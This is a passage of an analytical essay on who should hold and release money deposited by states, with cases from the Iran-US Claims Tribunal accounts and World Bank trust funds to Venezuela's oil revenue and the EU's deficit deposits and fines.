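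A company that promised to supply a share of the target of 200 million doses a year for ten years could earn the same share of the $1.5 billion. In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, so each could earn $225 million. This would be paid as a bonus of $3.50 a dose on about the first 64 million doses. For the rest of the ten years they had to sell at no more than $3.50 a dose. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the required standard, and the companies earned nothing unless countries asked for the vaccine.

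A company planning a factory in 2010 faced the risk that Italy would not pay in 2016. The World Bank took on this risk by putting the donors' pledges on its own balance sheet. If a donor paid late or not at all, the Bank had to cover the shortfall from its own funds. The companies could therefore rely on the Bank's credit, which is among the best in the world, and did not have to follow budget politics in six places.

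Such a guarantee would have fixed the main weakness of the Security Account. After Iran stopped refilling it, a custodian backed by the World Bank could have restored the balance and left the Bank to recover the money from Iran.

However, the Bank probably would not make such a promise for a forfeitable deposit. The vaccine donors wanted to pay, and most were rich governments with good credit. Their payments also depended on the companies' performance, not on their own conduct. A state that had just abandoned an agreement would be a much worse risk, and the Bank would have to collect the debt from one of its own members.

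### The Ukraine fund

In 2024 the Group of Seven agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to service the loans from the income on frozen Russian central bank assets, most of which were at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. On 10 October the World Bank's directors approved a fund to channel some of this money, according to the Bank's *F.O.R.T.I.S. Ukraine FIF Governance Framework*. ThePrint reported that only Russia objected.

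The United States paid its $20 billion into the fund on 10 December, the day after the Treasury signed the contract. Three days later the fund approved its first grants, worth $16 billion, mostly to keep Ukraine's government and public services running, according to Devex's *How the US helped protect a $20B promise to Ukraine*.

The speed mattered because Donald Trump was about to return to the White House. Under the contract, a contributor can cancel only its share of the money that the fund's Governing Committee has not yet allocated. Once the committee had approved $16 billion in grants, a new president could no longer cancel most of the American contribution. On those figures, the United States could still have asked for about $4 billion back.

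The Bank held the fund's money, served as its secretariat, and was one of the organizations that could receive grants and carry out the work. One of the first grants, for $1 billion, helped finance a program of economic reforms in Ukraine, according to the World Bank's *F.O.R.T.I.S. Ukraine Financial Intermediary Fund*. The Governing Committee had to approve the allocations, but because the Bank could also receive the money, it was a less detached custodian than the BIS was in the Lockerbie case.

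Russia, a member of the Bank, objected to the plan to pay for the loans with income from its own assets. It lost because membership gives a state a voice on the Bank's board but no veto over which funds the Bank accepts. A state depositing money at the Bank would therefore have to get its protection from the contract.

The fund survived the change of government in Washington. In April 2026 the World Bank still listed it among its channels of support for Ukraine (World Bank 2026).

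### The Gaza fund

On 17 November 2025 the UN Security Council called on the World Bank to help finance the reconstruction of Gaza, including through a dedicated trust fund. The Bank's directors approved the fund three days later. According to a World Bank summary of the meeting, they also accepted that it might start without the three donors and $200 million that the Bank normally requires.

The Bank's role in Gaza is even narrower than in Ukraine. *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Gaza Reconstruction and Development* (2025), the World Bank plan that the directors approved, has the Bank pass the money to the Board of Peace, which Trump leads. The board decides how to spend it "without approval, recommendation, or input from the World Bank". The Bank has no responsibility for the money after the transfer and will not help to recover any that the board misuses.

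The plan contains a default rule, which the Afghan fund in Basel lacks. If the Board of Peace was not operating within six months, the Bank would consult the donors about what to do next, and could close the fund and return each donor's share. The rule only requires the Bank to consult, but it sets a date for doing so.

The Bank also agreed to accept only money that is "not the subject of any international claims". Under that rule it would probably have turned away Iran's deposits in 1981, because hundreds of Americans hoped to collect from them. Even so, the Bank expected that victims of the conflict might sue and try to attach the fund. It planned to invoke its immunities but acknowledged that some risk would remain.

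Six months later, on 27 May 2026, a source familiar with the Board of Peace told the news agency AFP that the fund had received no money (Blackburn, 2026, *Trump Board of Peace's official Gaza reconstruction fund is empty, source says*), which would leave nothing to attach. The source said the fund was for a reconstruction phase that had not begun. Trump had said that the United States would contribute $10 billion, and three Gulf states had each promised at least $1 billion.

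Some donors had paid the board directly, through a JPMorgan account that had no independent transparency requirements, so the World Bank's audits did not cover this money. A trustee cannot make donors use its accounts, however well it runs them. *The Board of Peace and Funding for Gaza Reconstruction* (Hassan and Johnson, 2026) urged governments to stay away from the board until it had accepted major restructuring and robust oversight.

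In July the Bank was still presenting the fund to donors, according to *Remarks by Anna Bjerde* (2026), a speech by one of its managing directors. In September the board proposed 66 projects costing $2.45 billion over six months (AsiaOne, *Trump's Board of Peace proposes $3.1b blueprint to begin Gaza reconstruction*, 2026; the price in the title is in Singapore dollars). Reuters reported that by mid-November the wider peace plan, including reconstruction, had effectively stalled (Cornwell, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*, 2026).

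The board seems to have remained short of money. On 1 December, The Yeshiva World's *Board Of Peace Asks Israel To Hand Over Frozen PA Tax Money* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the board had asked Israel for tax revenues it was withholding from the Palestinian Authority. The report also said that the Authority had not consented. If so, the Bank might have to refuse the money under its own rule, because the Authority could claim it.

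### Why the donor contract does not suit a deposit

None of the funds described here has held a forfeitable deposit from a state. The Bank manages many other trust funds, and one of them may have done so, but that would depart from the Bank's usual work of collecting money to spend.

The closest arrangement is another fund for Ukraine, to which Japan has contributed $12.5 billion in promissory notes (written promises to pay). The notes support the Bank's own lending to Ukraine and had backed $7.5 billion in loans by April 2026, according to the World Bank. The Bank could presumably collect from Japan only if Ukraine did not repay. So the Bank does accept security from states, but Japan would lose its money through Ukraine's failure rather than its own, and the Bank could check its books to see whether Ukraine had paid. A deposit that secured a state's conduct in, say, a shared research program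 would need someone to judge that conduct.

The donor contract causes two problems for such a deposit. Suppose four states each put $1 billion into a fund on the terms of the Ukraine contract, to guarantee that they will stay in an agreement for ten years. A state that wants to leave in the third year can give notice to the Bank, wait three months, collect its $1 billion and then leave. The other three can stop this only by allocating the money before the state has done anything wrong.

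The second problem arises if the state leaves without giving notice and the governing body pays the others $1 billion in compensation. The contract divides whatever remains among the contributors in proportion to what each has paid in, so each of the four would own $750 million of the remaining $3 billion. The state that left would have lost only a quarter of its deposit, and the three that stayed would have paid for three quarters of their own compensation.

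The Bank can also resign as trustee on three months' notice and return the remaining money to the contributors. That is harmless when the fund pays for vaccines. But in a dispute between powerful members, the Bank might well prefer to resign, and the contributors would get their deposits back just when the money was needed as security.

Lawyers could fix all this by removing the right to cancel, giving each state its own account and requiring the Bank to stay until a successor took over. Once the states had signed, the new terms would be fairly secure, because in the Ukraine contract amending the standard terms requires every donor's written consent. The Bank's directors would have to approve an unfamiliar kind of fund, but they have approved unusual ones quickly when enough members wanted them.

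Getting the Bank to decide whether a state had broken its promise would be harder. The Bank has worked for years to keep its role as trustee separate from the decisions of the funds it serves. It clarified that role in a 2013 framework, which it updated in 2019, according to its *2018-2019 Trust Fund Annual Report*. Depositors would therefore need a separate body to make the ruling, like the vaccine donors' independent committee. But that committee judged vaccines against a technical standard, which is much easier than judging whether a government has acted in good faith.

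The remaining objection concerns the influence of the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, with about 16 percent of the votes. It cannot direct the Bank alone, but it can block changes to the Articles, and the Bank's president has always been American. The current president, Ajay Banga, joined the Board of Peace, and the Bretton Woods Project's *Banga's decision to join US-led Board of Peace raises questions* (2026) criticized his decision as a threat to the Bank's commitment to multilateralism. The article cites a report that Trump, as the board's chairman, could veto decisions that most members supported.

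The Bank had some grounds for involvement, since the Security Council had asked for its help and the Bank had expected some role in overseeing the board to protect its own interests. But its president now sat on a body that instructed the trustee. If the United States were a depositor, its rivals would worry less about the Bank's bookkeeping than about what the Bank would do if Washington objected to a payment.

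## The case for leaving the money with a party or its ally

The Dutch company, the BIS and the World Bank could not pay until someone instructed them to. A government that already controls the money can enforce a bargain by refusing to release the funds. It needs no tribunal or board of trustees, and it doesn't have to spend seven months setting up a custodian. On this view, neutrality matters less than control. The objection is that a government that can enforce the terms by itself can also change them. Since 1981 the United States has both enforced and changed the terms on Iranian money by itself, and since January 2026 it has also controlled Venezuela's oil revenue.

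The Security Account is probably the best argument for letting a party keep control of the money. When Iran stopped refilling the account, neither the Settlement Bank nor the Tribunal could make it resume payments. American officials had much more leverage in 1980, when they held Iran's frozen assets and Iran had to negotiate to get them back.

### The surplus at the New York Fed

The January 1981 settlement left one large account with one of the parties. The New York Fed held Dollar Account No. 1, which began with $3.667 billion for repaying syndicated loans. The money for disputed bank claims, in Dollar Account No. 2, stayed at the Bank of England.

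The New York account worked well for its main purpose, repaying the lenders. A representative of Iran put its balance at $479 million in March 1986, which implies that the lenders had received at least $3.2 billion by then. The Fed had good reason to pay them, since many were American banks.

The surplus caused more trouble because the terms for the New York account, unlike those for the London account, did not specify who would get any money left at the end. The United States still had the money more than five years later.

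Iran took the dispute to the Tribunal as part of Case A15. On 20 August 1986 the Tribunal ruled that any balance left after the remaining claims had to go to Iran. It told the two governments to negotiate how much to keep back for those claims and how to release the United States from liability for running the account. The talks were meant to fulfil the general declaration's promise to restore Iran's financial position, as far as possible, to what it had been before the freeze. After four months either government could return to the Tribunal.

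The governments met three times between October and December. The United States published a notice giving banks less than four weeks to register their claims, which came to $56.7 million. It raised the reserve to $63 million because the account had earned less interest than had accrued on the loans. Iran denied that the banks were owed anything from the account, but accepted the reserve to get the rest immediately.

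By early 1987 nobody disputed that Iran should receive about $450 million. The United States still did not pay, because groups in Lebanon were holding American hostages and statements by senior Iranian officials had made payment look like a concession. It asked the Tribunal to declare that the money was unrelated to the hostages and to make Iran explain the officials' remarks. It also wanted Iran to deliver a signed release and indemnity to an intermediary before the transfer, and it asked to send the money to a trust account that would pay only on a further order from the Tribunal.

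The American worry about ransom was reasonable, but the hostages in Lebanon were unrelated to the bank loans of the 1970s. The United States had accepted the amount of the debt and was adding conditions to it, which it could do only because the money was in New York. Even the government holding the money now wanted an escrow.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* of 4 May 1987 rejected almost all of this. Iran's prime minister and the speaker of its parliament had both denied any link between the money and the hostages, and the Tribunal saw no room for doubt. It refused the escrow and wrote the release into the award, to take effect when Iran was paid. Iran's representative had offered much the same exchange at the hearing: "Give us back our money; we will give you a release." The Tribunal ordered the United States to have the Fed immediately transfer everything above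 the reserve to Bank Markazi's account at the Bank of England.

The United States complied, agreeing to return about $454 million of the $520 million then in the account and keeping $66 million, the reserve plus interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*. The newspaper reported that the government had delayed the payment until satisfied that it could not be mistaken for ransom.

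The neutral account in Amsterdam handled payments better because, once the Tribunal had made an award, no official in Washington or Tehran could hold up the money while asking for something else. Delay alone is weak evidence against the Fed, though, since the neutral account in London took even longer to empty. In 1996 some of its remaining money went into Iran's $15 million deposit in Amsterdam.

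The United States also complied with its order far more quickly than Iran did with its duty to refill the Security Account. The United States had the easier task, since it only had to hand over Iran's money, while Iran had to lock up its own. It also had a strong reason not to defy the Tribunal, because American claimants were still waiting for large awards from it. Custody by a party worked in this case because a tribunal could give the holder orders and the holder had an interest in obeying them.

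### The $6 billion in Qatar

Iran had no such tribunal to rely on in 2023, when it made another exchange of prisoners and money with the United States. South Korean refiners had bought Iranian oil, but American sanctions kept Iran from using the payments, which were held in two South Korean banks. South Korea had no quarrel of its own with Iran, but it was an American ally and its banks could not risk losing access to dollars. In January 2021, while Iran was pressing for the money, its Revolutionary Guards seized a South Korean tanker, and Iran cited pollution as the reason.

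In September 2023 the United States and Iran each freed five prisoners, and about $6 billion moved from South Korea to accounts in Qatar. Qatar had mediated between the two governments and was on good terms with both, although it hosts a major American air base. Iran could not withdraw cash and could use the money only for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, with payments going to the sellers under American oversight.

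Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the exchange. Within days, American officials told members of Congress that they had agreed with Qatar not to let Iran use the money for the time being. Iran replied that the United States could not go back on the deal. Iran had armed and financed Hamas for years, but American officials said at the time that they had seen no evidence that Iran directed the attack.

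Supporters of control think this is how custody should work. When circumstances changed, the United States kept $6 billion out of Iran's reach without asking a court or waiting for a vote. A neutral custodian would have had to pay for any permitted purchase that Iran requested.

In 2023, however, Iran released the prisoners while the money was still in an account that Washington could block by asking Qatar. The January 1981 escrow had protected Iran against this danger by moving the money out of American control before the hostages were released. Iran still owned the money in 2023, but the halt on using it had no deadline. Almost three years later, the two governments were still arguing over $6 billion in Qatar, apparently the same money.

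Moving the money from Seoul to Qatar gave Iran little protection. Qatari banks held the money, but Iran still needed American consent to spend it.

### The frozen funds in the 2026 memorandum

Iran tried to get firmer terms in 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun on 28 February. On 17 June, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a fourteen-paragraph memorandum meant to end the fighting and open 60 days of talks on a final deal. Paragraph 11 dealt with the release of Iran's frozen funds.

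The governments disagreed about when the release was due. *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a client alert by the American law firm Gibson Dunn, listed it among the aims of a final agreement. But Krauss (2026) reported in *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* that the memorandum also made the final talks "subject to the beginning of the implementation" of five paragraphs, including paragraph 11. The other four covered the ceasefire, the American naval blockade, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and oil sales, all matters for immediate action. Iran therefore had a fairly good argument that it should receive some of the money before it negotiated about anything else.

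Iranian officials talked as if the money was coming soon. Before the signing, Mohsen Rezaei, an adviser to the supreme leader, called the release of $24 billion "a test of trust", according to CNA's *Iran says frozen funds key to progress in US talks* (2026). Abdolnaser Hemmati, the central bank governor, said that the drafters had studied past cases and that the American obligations were clear and enforceable. He said the bank would check after the signing that it could actually use the money, and would itself decide how to spend it, according to CFi.CN's *伊朗央行行长：谅解备忘录规定美有义务解冻伊资产* (2026). A week later he said the memorandum provided for gradual releases during the talks, according to Sputnik Iran's *تشریح جزئیات اقتصادی تفاهمنامه ایران و آمریکا از زبان همتی* (2026).

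The American version was much narrower. The News International's *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the United States and Qatar were working on a plan to start with $6 billion held in Qatar, which Iran could spend on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. These limits were much the same as in 2023. The plan could serve as a model for releasing more of an estimated $100 billion, according to the same report. On 23 June, Iran announced that the two sides had agreed to release $12 billion. Washington did not confirm this, and American officials suggested that Iran would spend the money on American goods, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026).

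Hemmati's claim that his bank would choose how to spend the money is hard to reconcile with the American position. Under that position, Iran would have owned the account but could have used it only to place approved orders, perhaps only with American suppliers.

On 29 June Pezeshkian said that Iran would get back $6 billion of the $12 billion it had in Qatar and was working to recover the rest (Xinhua, *Iran's president says 6-bln-USD frozen funds in Qatar to be released*, 2026). The next day, *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar* (Subash, 2026) reported American officials' reply that they had released nothing so far. Iran was then about to send a technical team to Doha to pursue the matter. Two American envoys were already there, but Qatar said they had come to see the mediators, not to negotiate directly with Iran (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran to hold talks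 for release of frozen funds in Qatar*).

A week later the memorandum was collapsing. Iran had attacked ships that avoided its approved route through the strait, and the United States began new airstrikes on 7 July. It then restored the blockade and revoked the waivers for Iranian oil exports it had issued on 22 June. The memorandum expired on 17 August without a final deal, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026), which republished an Al Jazeera article.

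Iran had probably received none of the frozen money by December 2026. The United States last made a clear statement on the subject on 30 June, when it said nothing had been released, and it is unlikely to have approved a payment after going back to war and withdrawing the oil waivers.

The oil waivers show how fast a party can enforce a bargain when it controls the benefit. The United States granted and revoked them in less than four weeks, whereas the Tribunal took eight years just to rule that Iran had breached its duty to refill the Security Account. But the United States could move that quickly because no third party had to decide who had broken the agreement. Each government accused the other of violating it first, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). Iran argued that the memorandum let it manage traffic through the strait. The United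 States disagreed and acted on its own reading.

The penalty did not produce compliance either. Iran's foreign ministry said it would follow a principle of "commitment for commitment" and would see no reason to keep its promises if the United States went on breaking its own. In mid-July, when Krauss took stock of the agreement, the strait was largely closed. The frozen funds do not explain all of this, since the two countries were bombing each other's forces. Still, Iran had little reason to hold back for money it doubted it would ever receive.

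The United States also had limited power to release the money. Gibson Dunn pointed out that many other countries held restricted Iranian assets and that none of them had signed the memorandum. The United States could stop them from paying by threatening sanctions, but it needed those countries and their banks to cooperate to get the money to Iran.

### Venezuela's oil revenue

Venezuela's oil account is a more favorable example of custody by a party. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, the United States took control of the country's oil exports. Buyers' payments went first to a short-term account in Qatar. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in January that Venezuela had received $300 million from the account and that $200 million remained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela’s Oil Industry* reports that the remaining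 money had also gone to Venezuela by February, and that the administration said it would use US Treasury accounts from then on.

The United States decides when to release the money. Rubio said Venezuela had agreed to submit a monthly budget request to the State Department. If the department approves, the money goes back to Venezuela for infrastructure and humanitarian needs. As with the levy on Iraq's oil, the money reaches the account before the owner can spend it, but a single foreign government controls this account.

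Most of the Venezuelan oil money has moved quickly. A KPMG report that the State Department released in November put the proceeds through September at $12.26 billion, including small amounts from gold, minerals and fertilizer. Almost 99 percent had gone back to Venezuela, and $168.6 million remained in the Treasury's escrow account on 30 September, according to Naharnet's *US returns over $12 bn in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Returned US$12.1B of Venezuelan Oil Cash* (2026) put the amount returned at $12.11 billion. By contrast, the Afghan fund at the BIS has paid out little or nothing in four years.

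Most of the returned money reached people and companies in Venezuela through currency sales by commercial banks. About $133 million went directly to services and supplies the government needed. The approved payments included $8.7 million for old vaccine debts and $5 million for a Miami law firm.

For months, though, outsiders could not check any of this. The Council on Foreign Relations complained in June that the administration had published no accounts, and that a State Department witness in April had not known how much was left in the Treasury accounts. The KPMG report provided much of the missing information, but the names of the 20 buyers were redacted.

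The totals are also hard to reconcile. The Council on Foreign Relations article used tanker-tracking data to estimate that Venezuela had exported about $8 billion of oil from January to April, including $3.7 billion in April. If exports had continued at April's level, they would have exceeded $26 billion by the end of September, more than twice KPMG's figure. Late payments, lower sales after April or a poor estimate could explain the difference. A custodian that both sides trusted would publish enough for readers to identify the cause.

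The high rate of return is weaker evidence for party custody than it looks, because the two governments have not yet had a serious dispute over the money. Venezuela's interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, has largely given Washington the economic concessions it wanted, so Washington has had little reason to refuse her requests. The United States can revoke its sanctions waivers at any time, and it has published no list of steps that would earn Venezuela lasting relief.

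Washington is also under pressure to ask for more. Venezuela wants access to $5 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset issued by the International Monetary Fund, which Venezuela has been unable to use since 2019. The Council on Foreign Relations article urged the United States to allow this only in return for concrete steps toward democracy. That may well be good policy, but any government that controls another country's money will get such advice, and some of the new conditions will be unrelated to its reason for holding the money.

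### The holder's own deposit

In all of these cases the United States controlled someone else's money and had posted none of its own. Under an agreement with forfeitable deposits, every member has to put up money, including the one that holds the deposits.

Suppose four states each deposit $1 billion and one of them holds all the money. If another state quits, the holder keeps that state's $1 billion and can use it to compensate the rest. If the holder quits, it loses nothing and still has $3 billion that belongs to the others. The deposits therefore bind every member except the holder, which is in the best position to cheat.

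Dividing the deposits among the parties does not solve this. If each of the four states splits its $1 billion equally among the other three, each ends up holding $1 billion of the others' money. A state that quits loses its own deposit but can keep what it holds, so it has no net loss and the deposits deter no one. In 1980, Iran and the United States likewise each held something the other badly wanted, and they still needed outsiders to make the exchange.

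## Who decides that a deposit is lost, and whether any state has lost one

Supporters of a neutral custodian want someone other than the holder of the money to decide when to pay it out, whereas supporters of custody by a party want one government to hold the money and make that decision. The disagreement matters most for a forfeitable deposit, because someone has to decide that a government has permanently lost its money. No state appears to have lost a deposit this way. The European Union came closest. Its rules could have required euro-area governments to hand over deposits and then forfeit them, but it never collected one.

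### An instruction that needs no judgment

A bank can check that a letter is correctly signed and names a sum, but not whether a government has acted in good faith. If it tried to judge that, the losing side would stop trusting it. The custodian therefore needs instructions it can follow without judging the dispute itself. Those instructions have come from four kinds of source.

The fastest way to decide whether a condition has been met is a certificate from an intermediary, such as the one Algeria gave in January 1981. But a certificate is one government's word, with no hearing or appeal, so it suits facts that everyone can see. Algeria's certificate would have settled very little if the condition had been that Iran treat the hostages decently.

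A tribunal can deal with disputed facts because it hears both sides, gives reasons and can determine how much is owed. But it is slow and, as Case A28 showed, may not issue an order that a custodian could carry out.

If payment depends on an outside event with a deadline, as in the Lockerbie escrow, no judge has to decide, but whoever controls the event controls the money. For a deposit that a member loses on leaving, the obvious event is the written notice a state normally gives when it withdraws from a treaty, which the custodian could treat as an instruction to pay. But a state with $1 billion at stake would not give notice. It would stop cooperating and insist that it was still a member.

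A board can handle a quiet exit of that kind because it can weigh a member's conduct and extend a deadline for good reason. But the people on it usually represent governments that have other dealings with the accused member, and the outcome may depend on the voting rule as much as on the facts.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they must find | Default rule | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
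| London escrow, January 1981 | Algerian government | 52 named people have left Iran | Money waits, but returns to the United States if either government gives notice and 72 hours pass | Neither government for long |
| Security Account | The Tribunal | Iran owes a stated sum | Money stays until the Tribunal's President certifies that Iran has satisfied every award | American claimants, who keep their security |
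| Lockerbie escrow | UN Security Council and US government | Libya's sanctions and terrorism listing should end | After eight months, most of the unpaid money returns to Libya | Libya |
| Fund for the Afghan People | Four trustees, unanimously | A payment fits the fund's purpose | Money stays in Basel with no deadline | Any trustee who opposes payment |
| World Bank's Ukraine fund | Governing Committee | A grant fits the fund's purpose | Unallocated money stays until a donor cancels on three months' notice | A donor that wants its money back |
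| World Bank's Gaza fund | Board of Peace | A use for the money | If the board is not operating after six months, the Bank consults donors and may return their shares | Donors with second thoughts |
| Iran's money in Qatar | US government, with Qatar's help | A purchase is humanitarian | Money stays with no deadline | United States |
| Venezuela's oil revenue | US State Department | A monthly budget request is acceptable | Money stays in a US Treasury account | United States |

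In the Afghan fund and both accounts under American control, the people who make the decision also gain from delay, so they can benefit by doing nothing. The London escrow and the Security Account avoided this by giving the decision to someone with no stake in how long it took.

### How the default rule settles a deadlock

Take a state, A, that has posted $1 billion under an agreement with B, C and D. B and C accuse A of breaking the agreement, and D, which is A's ally, disagrees. The rules say that the other three members must decide unanimously by 31 December. They vote two to one to take the deposit, which is not enough, and the deadline passes. What happens next depends entirely on the default rule:

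- If the deposit goes back to its owner, A recovers $1 billion. It needed only one friend.
- If the deposit is lost, A forfeits $1 billion. To save it, A would have had to persuade all three, including its accusers.
- If the deposit stays where it is, A has lost nothing formally but cannot spend the money. At 4 percent interest the account grows by $40 million a year while the members argue.

The evidence and the votes are the same in each case. If the default favors the owner, A could offer D almost anything worth less than $1 billion for its vote. If the default is forfeiture, a single hostile member could take an innocent state's money, and few governments would join on those terms.

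Under the 1981 escrow for disputed bank claims, either side could take a deadlock to arbitration, so neither could win by refusing to settle. Arbitration seems the best default for a large deposit, although it brings the delay that comes with any tribunal.

Members will also consider the chance of a deadlock before they break the agreement. If A thinks there is one chance in ten that the others will take its $1 billion deposit, its expected loss is about $100 million. Leaving aside its reputation, A will quit for any advantage larger than that. Doubling the deposit would help only if it did not make the others more reluctant to vote to take it.

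### Security for a debt and a penalty for breach

The Security Account secured a debt, so Iran could lose only what the Tribunal found it owed, and whatever is left at the end belongs to Iran. If a deposit is a penalty, the owner loses all of it for breaking a promise, however little damage the breach does. Suppose a state deposits $1 billion and then commits a breach that does $200 million of damage. It gets back $800 million if the deposit is security and nothing if it is a penalty.

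Iran lost none of the balance when it failed to refill the account, because the Accords did not require it to forfeit the money for a breach.

When a deposit serves as security, the decision-maker has to determine the amount of the loss, and sometimes, as with the American loss in Case A28, there is no amount to find. A penalty requires only a finding that the member broke its promise.

A penalty makes a finding of breach much harder to reach. A government that would lose $1 billion for either a serious or a doubtful breach will fight both findings equally hard, and the other members may prefer to find no breach. One remedy is to raise the penalty in steps, as the EU tried to do.

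### The deposits in the EU's fiscal rules

The EU limits a member government's annual deficit to 3 percent of GDP. The limit matters especially to euro area members because one government's reckless borrowing can damage their shared currency. The rules have always included penalties. The original version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997) made a deposit the normal first sanction and turned it into a fine if the deficit was still too high after two years.

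The ministers in the Council never used this power. In November 2003 they declined to move France and Germany a step closer to sanctions, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, had recommended it.

After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU tried to make penalties quicker and harder to block. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) set out three steps for euro-area governments, each worth 0.2 percent of the previous year's GDP:

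1. A government that drifted from its medium-term budget goal and failed to act on a warning could have to lodge an interest-bearing deposit with the Commission.
2. If the Council then found that the government had an excessive deficit, the deposit would stop earning interest for it. The Commission could also ask for an interest-free deposit straight away if the breach was particularly serious.
3. If the Council found that the government had taken no effective action to correct the deficit, the deposit would become a fine.

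The government would first lend the money at interest, then lend it without interest, and finally lose it. In 2016, 0.2 percent of Spain's GDP was more than €2 billion.

These deposits differ from a true forfeitable deposit because governments did not pay them on joining the euro. The Commission would have had to collect them from a government that was already in breach and short of cash, much as the Settlement Bank depended on Iran to refill the Security Account. The Commission would also have held the deposit while recommending what should happen to it, so the custodian and the accuser would have been the same body.

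Under the chapter on *Sanctions in the corrective part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the Commission had 20 days to recommend a fine after a finding that a government had taken no effective action. The fine then took effect unless ministers rejected it within ten days by a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their population. Only euro-area ministers could vote, excluding the accused government's minister.

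A deadlock at the end of the process therefore led to a fine. Before that, the Council had to adopt the finding of no effective action by an ordinary vote, and the Commission had to recommend a penalty.

### Spain and Portugal in 2016

The system was first fully tested on 12 July 2016, when the Council found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action. Spain's 2015 deficit was 5.1 percent of GDP, against a target of 4.2 percent, according to Public Finance Focus' *EU agrees to waive fiscal fines for Spain and Portugal*. Both governments had ten days to ask for a lower fine.

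The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) acknowledged that the finding legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine. The rules also let the Commission recommend cancelling the fine, which it did on 27 July. The Council agreed on 8 August to impose no fines and gave both countries new deadlines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016). The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) is still titled a decision "on imposing a fine on Portugal", although the fine was zero.

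The voting rule did not prevent this and may even have contributed to it. The rule was meant to make fines hard to block, so the Council adopted whatever the Commission recommended unless a qualified majority voted to change it. Ministers who wanted a real fine would have needed that same majority to change a lenient recommendation.

Pierre Moscovici, the economics commissioner, said that a rigid approach would have been "counterproductive and punitive", according to EU Reporter. He had a point, since a fine adds to the deficit it punishes. Spain also had only an acting government after two recent inconclusive elections. But the full fine would have cost Spain less than a quarter of what it had borrowed beyond its target in 2015, so it would not have been a crushing penalty.

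### Whether the EU ever took a deposit

As far as the record shows, no euro-area government has lodged either kind of deposit. The Commission would have had to recommend one, and a 2020 staff review found that it had refrained from proposing financial sanctions. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the review described both the Commission and the Council as reluctant to impose them. No government had paid a fine for its deficit by November 2026, when Xinhua reported that Bulgaria could become the first in the euro area to do so.

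The Council did impose a different kind of fine under the 2011 regulation. Parltrack's *Economic governance*, a record of the regulation's history, lists a May 2015 Commission report on an investigation into manipulated statistics in Spain. That July the Council fined Spain €18.93 million because authorities in the Valencia region had misreported deficit data. Spain challenged the fine in the EU's Court of Justice and lost.

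A year before ministers spared Spain a fine of about €2 billion, they made it pay one about a hundredth of that size. The smaller case was easier to judge because it depended on whether officials had reported figures correctly, while the larger one required deciding whether a government had tried hard enough.

### Smaller fines after the 2024 reform

The Commission concluded that the fines had been too large to use. In 2022 it proposed lowering them to "de-constrain" their use, and the EU lowered them in its 2024 fiscal reform. A government that fails to act on a formal notice from the Council now faces a fine of up to 0.05 percent of GDP, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. It must pay again every six months until the Council is satisfied.

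The reform left the 2011 deposits in law. In October 2025 the Commission proposed to delete both and align the earlier fine with the new approach. Members of the Parliament's economic committee supported the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Alignment with the EU economic governance framework*. On 8 June 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to make sanctions gradual and less severe but more automatic, according to Bion's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council*. Both institutions still had to approve the deal.

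The new rules were apparently in force by November, since Bulgaria then faced a fine capped at 0.02 percent of GDP. That cap is lower than the 0.05 percent in the 2024 reform, probably because it applies earlier, before the Council gives formal notice. The EU never held a deposit, and it has now abolished them if the final text kept the Commission's deletions.

Bulgaria joined the euro only in January 2026. Its deficit rose from 3 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4 percent in 2025, and the Commission expected 5 percent for 2026. *El Ecofin abre un procedimiento por déficit excesivo a Bulgaria* (Barcos, 2026) reported that the Council opened an excessive deficit procedure against it on 10 July. *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that on 24 November the Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective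 action. Hungary does not use the euro, so only Bulgaria faced a fine under these rules.

The fine could reach €23 million, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС може накласти штраф до 23 млн євро на Болгарію*. That is about a hundredth of what Bulgaria was expected to borrow above the 3 percent limit in 2026. Even if Bulgaria had to pay the fine twice a year, it would borrow far more than it paid.

Prime Minister Roumen Radev called the fine "symbolic" in financial terms but said it would hurt Bulgaria's reputation, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). He thought it unfair because Bulgaria planned to cut its deficit faster than other governments in the same position. He also said that nobody had ever paid under the old ceiling because it was so high.

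A fine cut to a tenth of its size deters as well as before only if it is ten times as likely to be imposed. Making a fine smaller but more likely may be worthwhile when the original chance of imposing it was close to zero. It would work poorly for a deposit that has to outweigh a large gain from leaving, since a state could accept a small, certain loss and leave anyway.

### Why nobody paid

One possible explanation for the lack of fines is that the threat of them was enough to make governments comply. There is some evidence for this. European Sources Online's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016) reports that on the day of the Council's finding in 2016, Spain's acting economy minister suggested raising corporate taxes to avoid a fine. In its 2020 review, the Commission also thought that examining draft budgets encouraged governments to take the rules into account, although they had done little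 in response to its follow-up letters.

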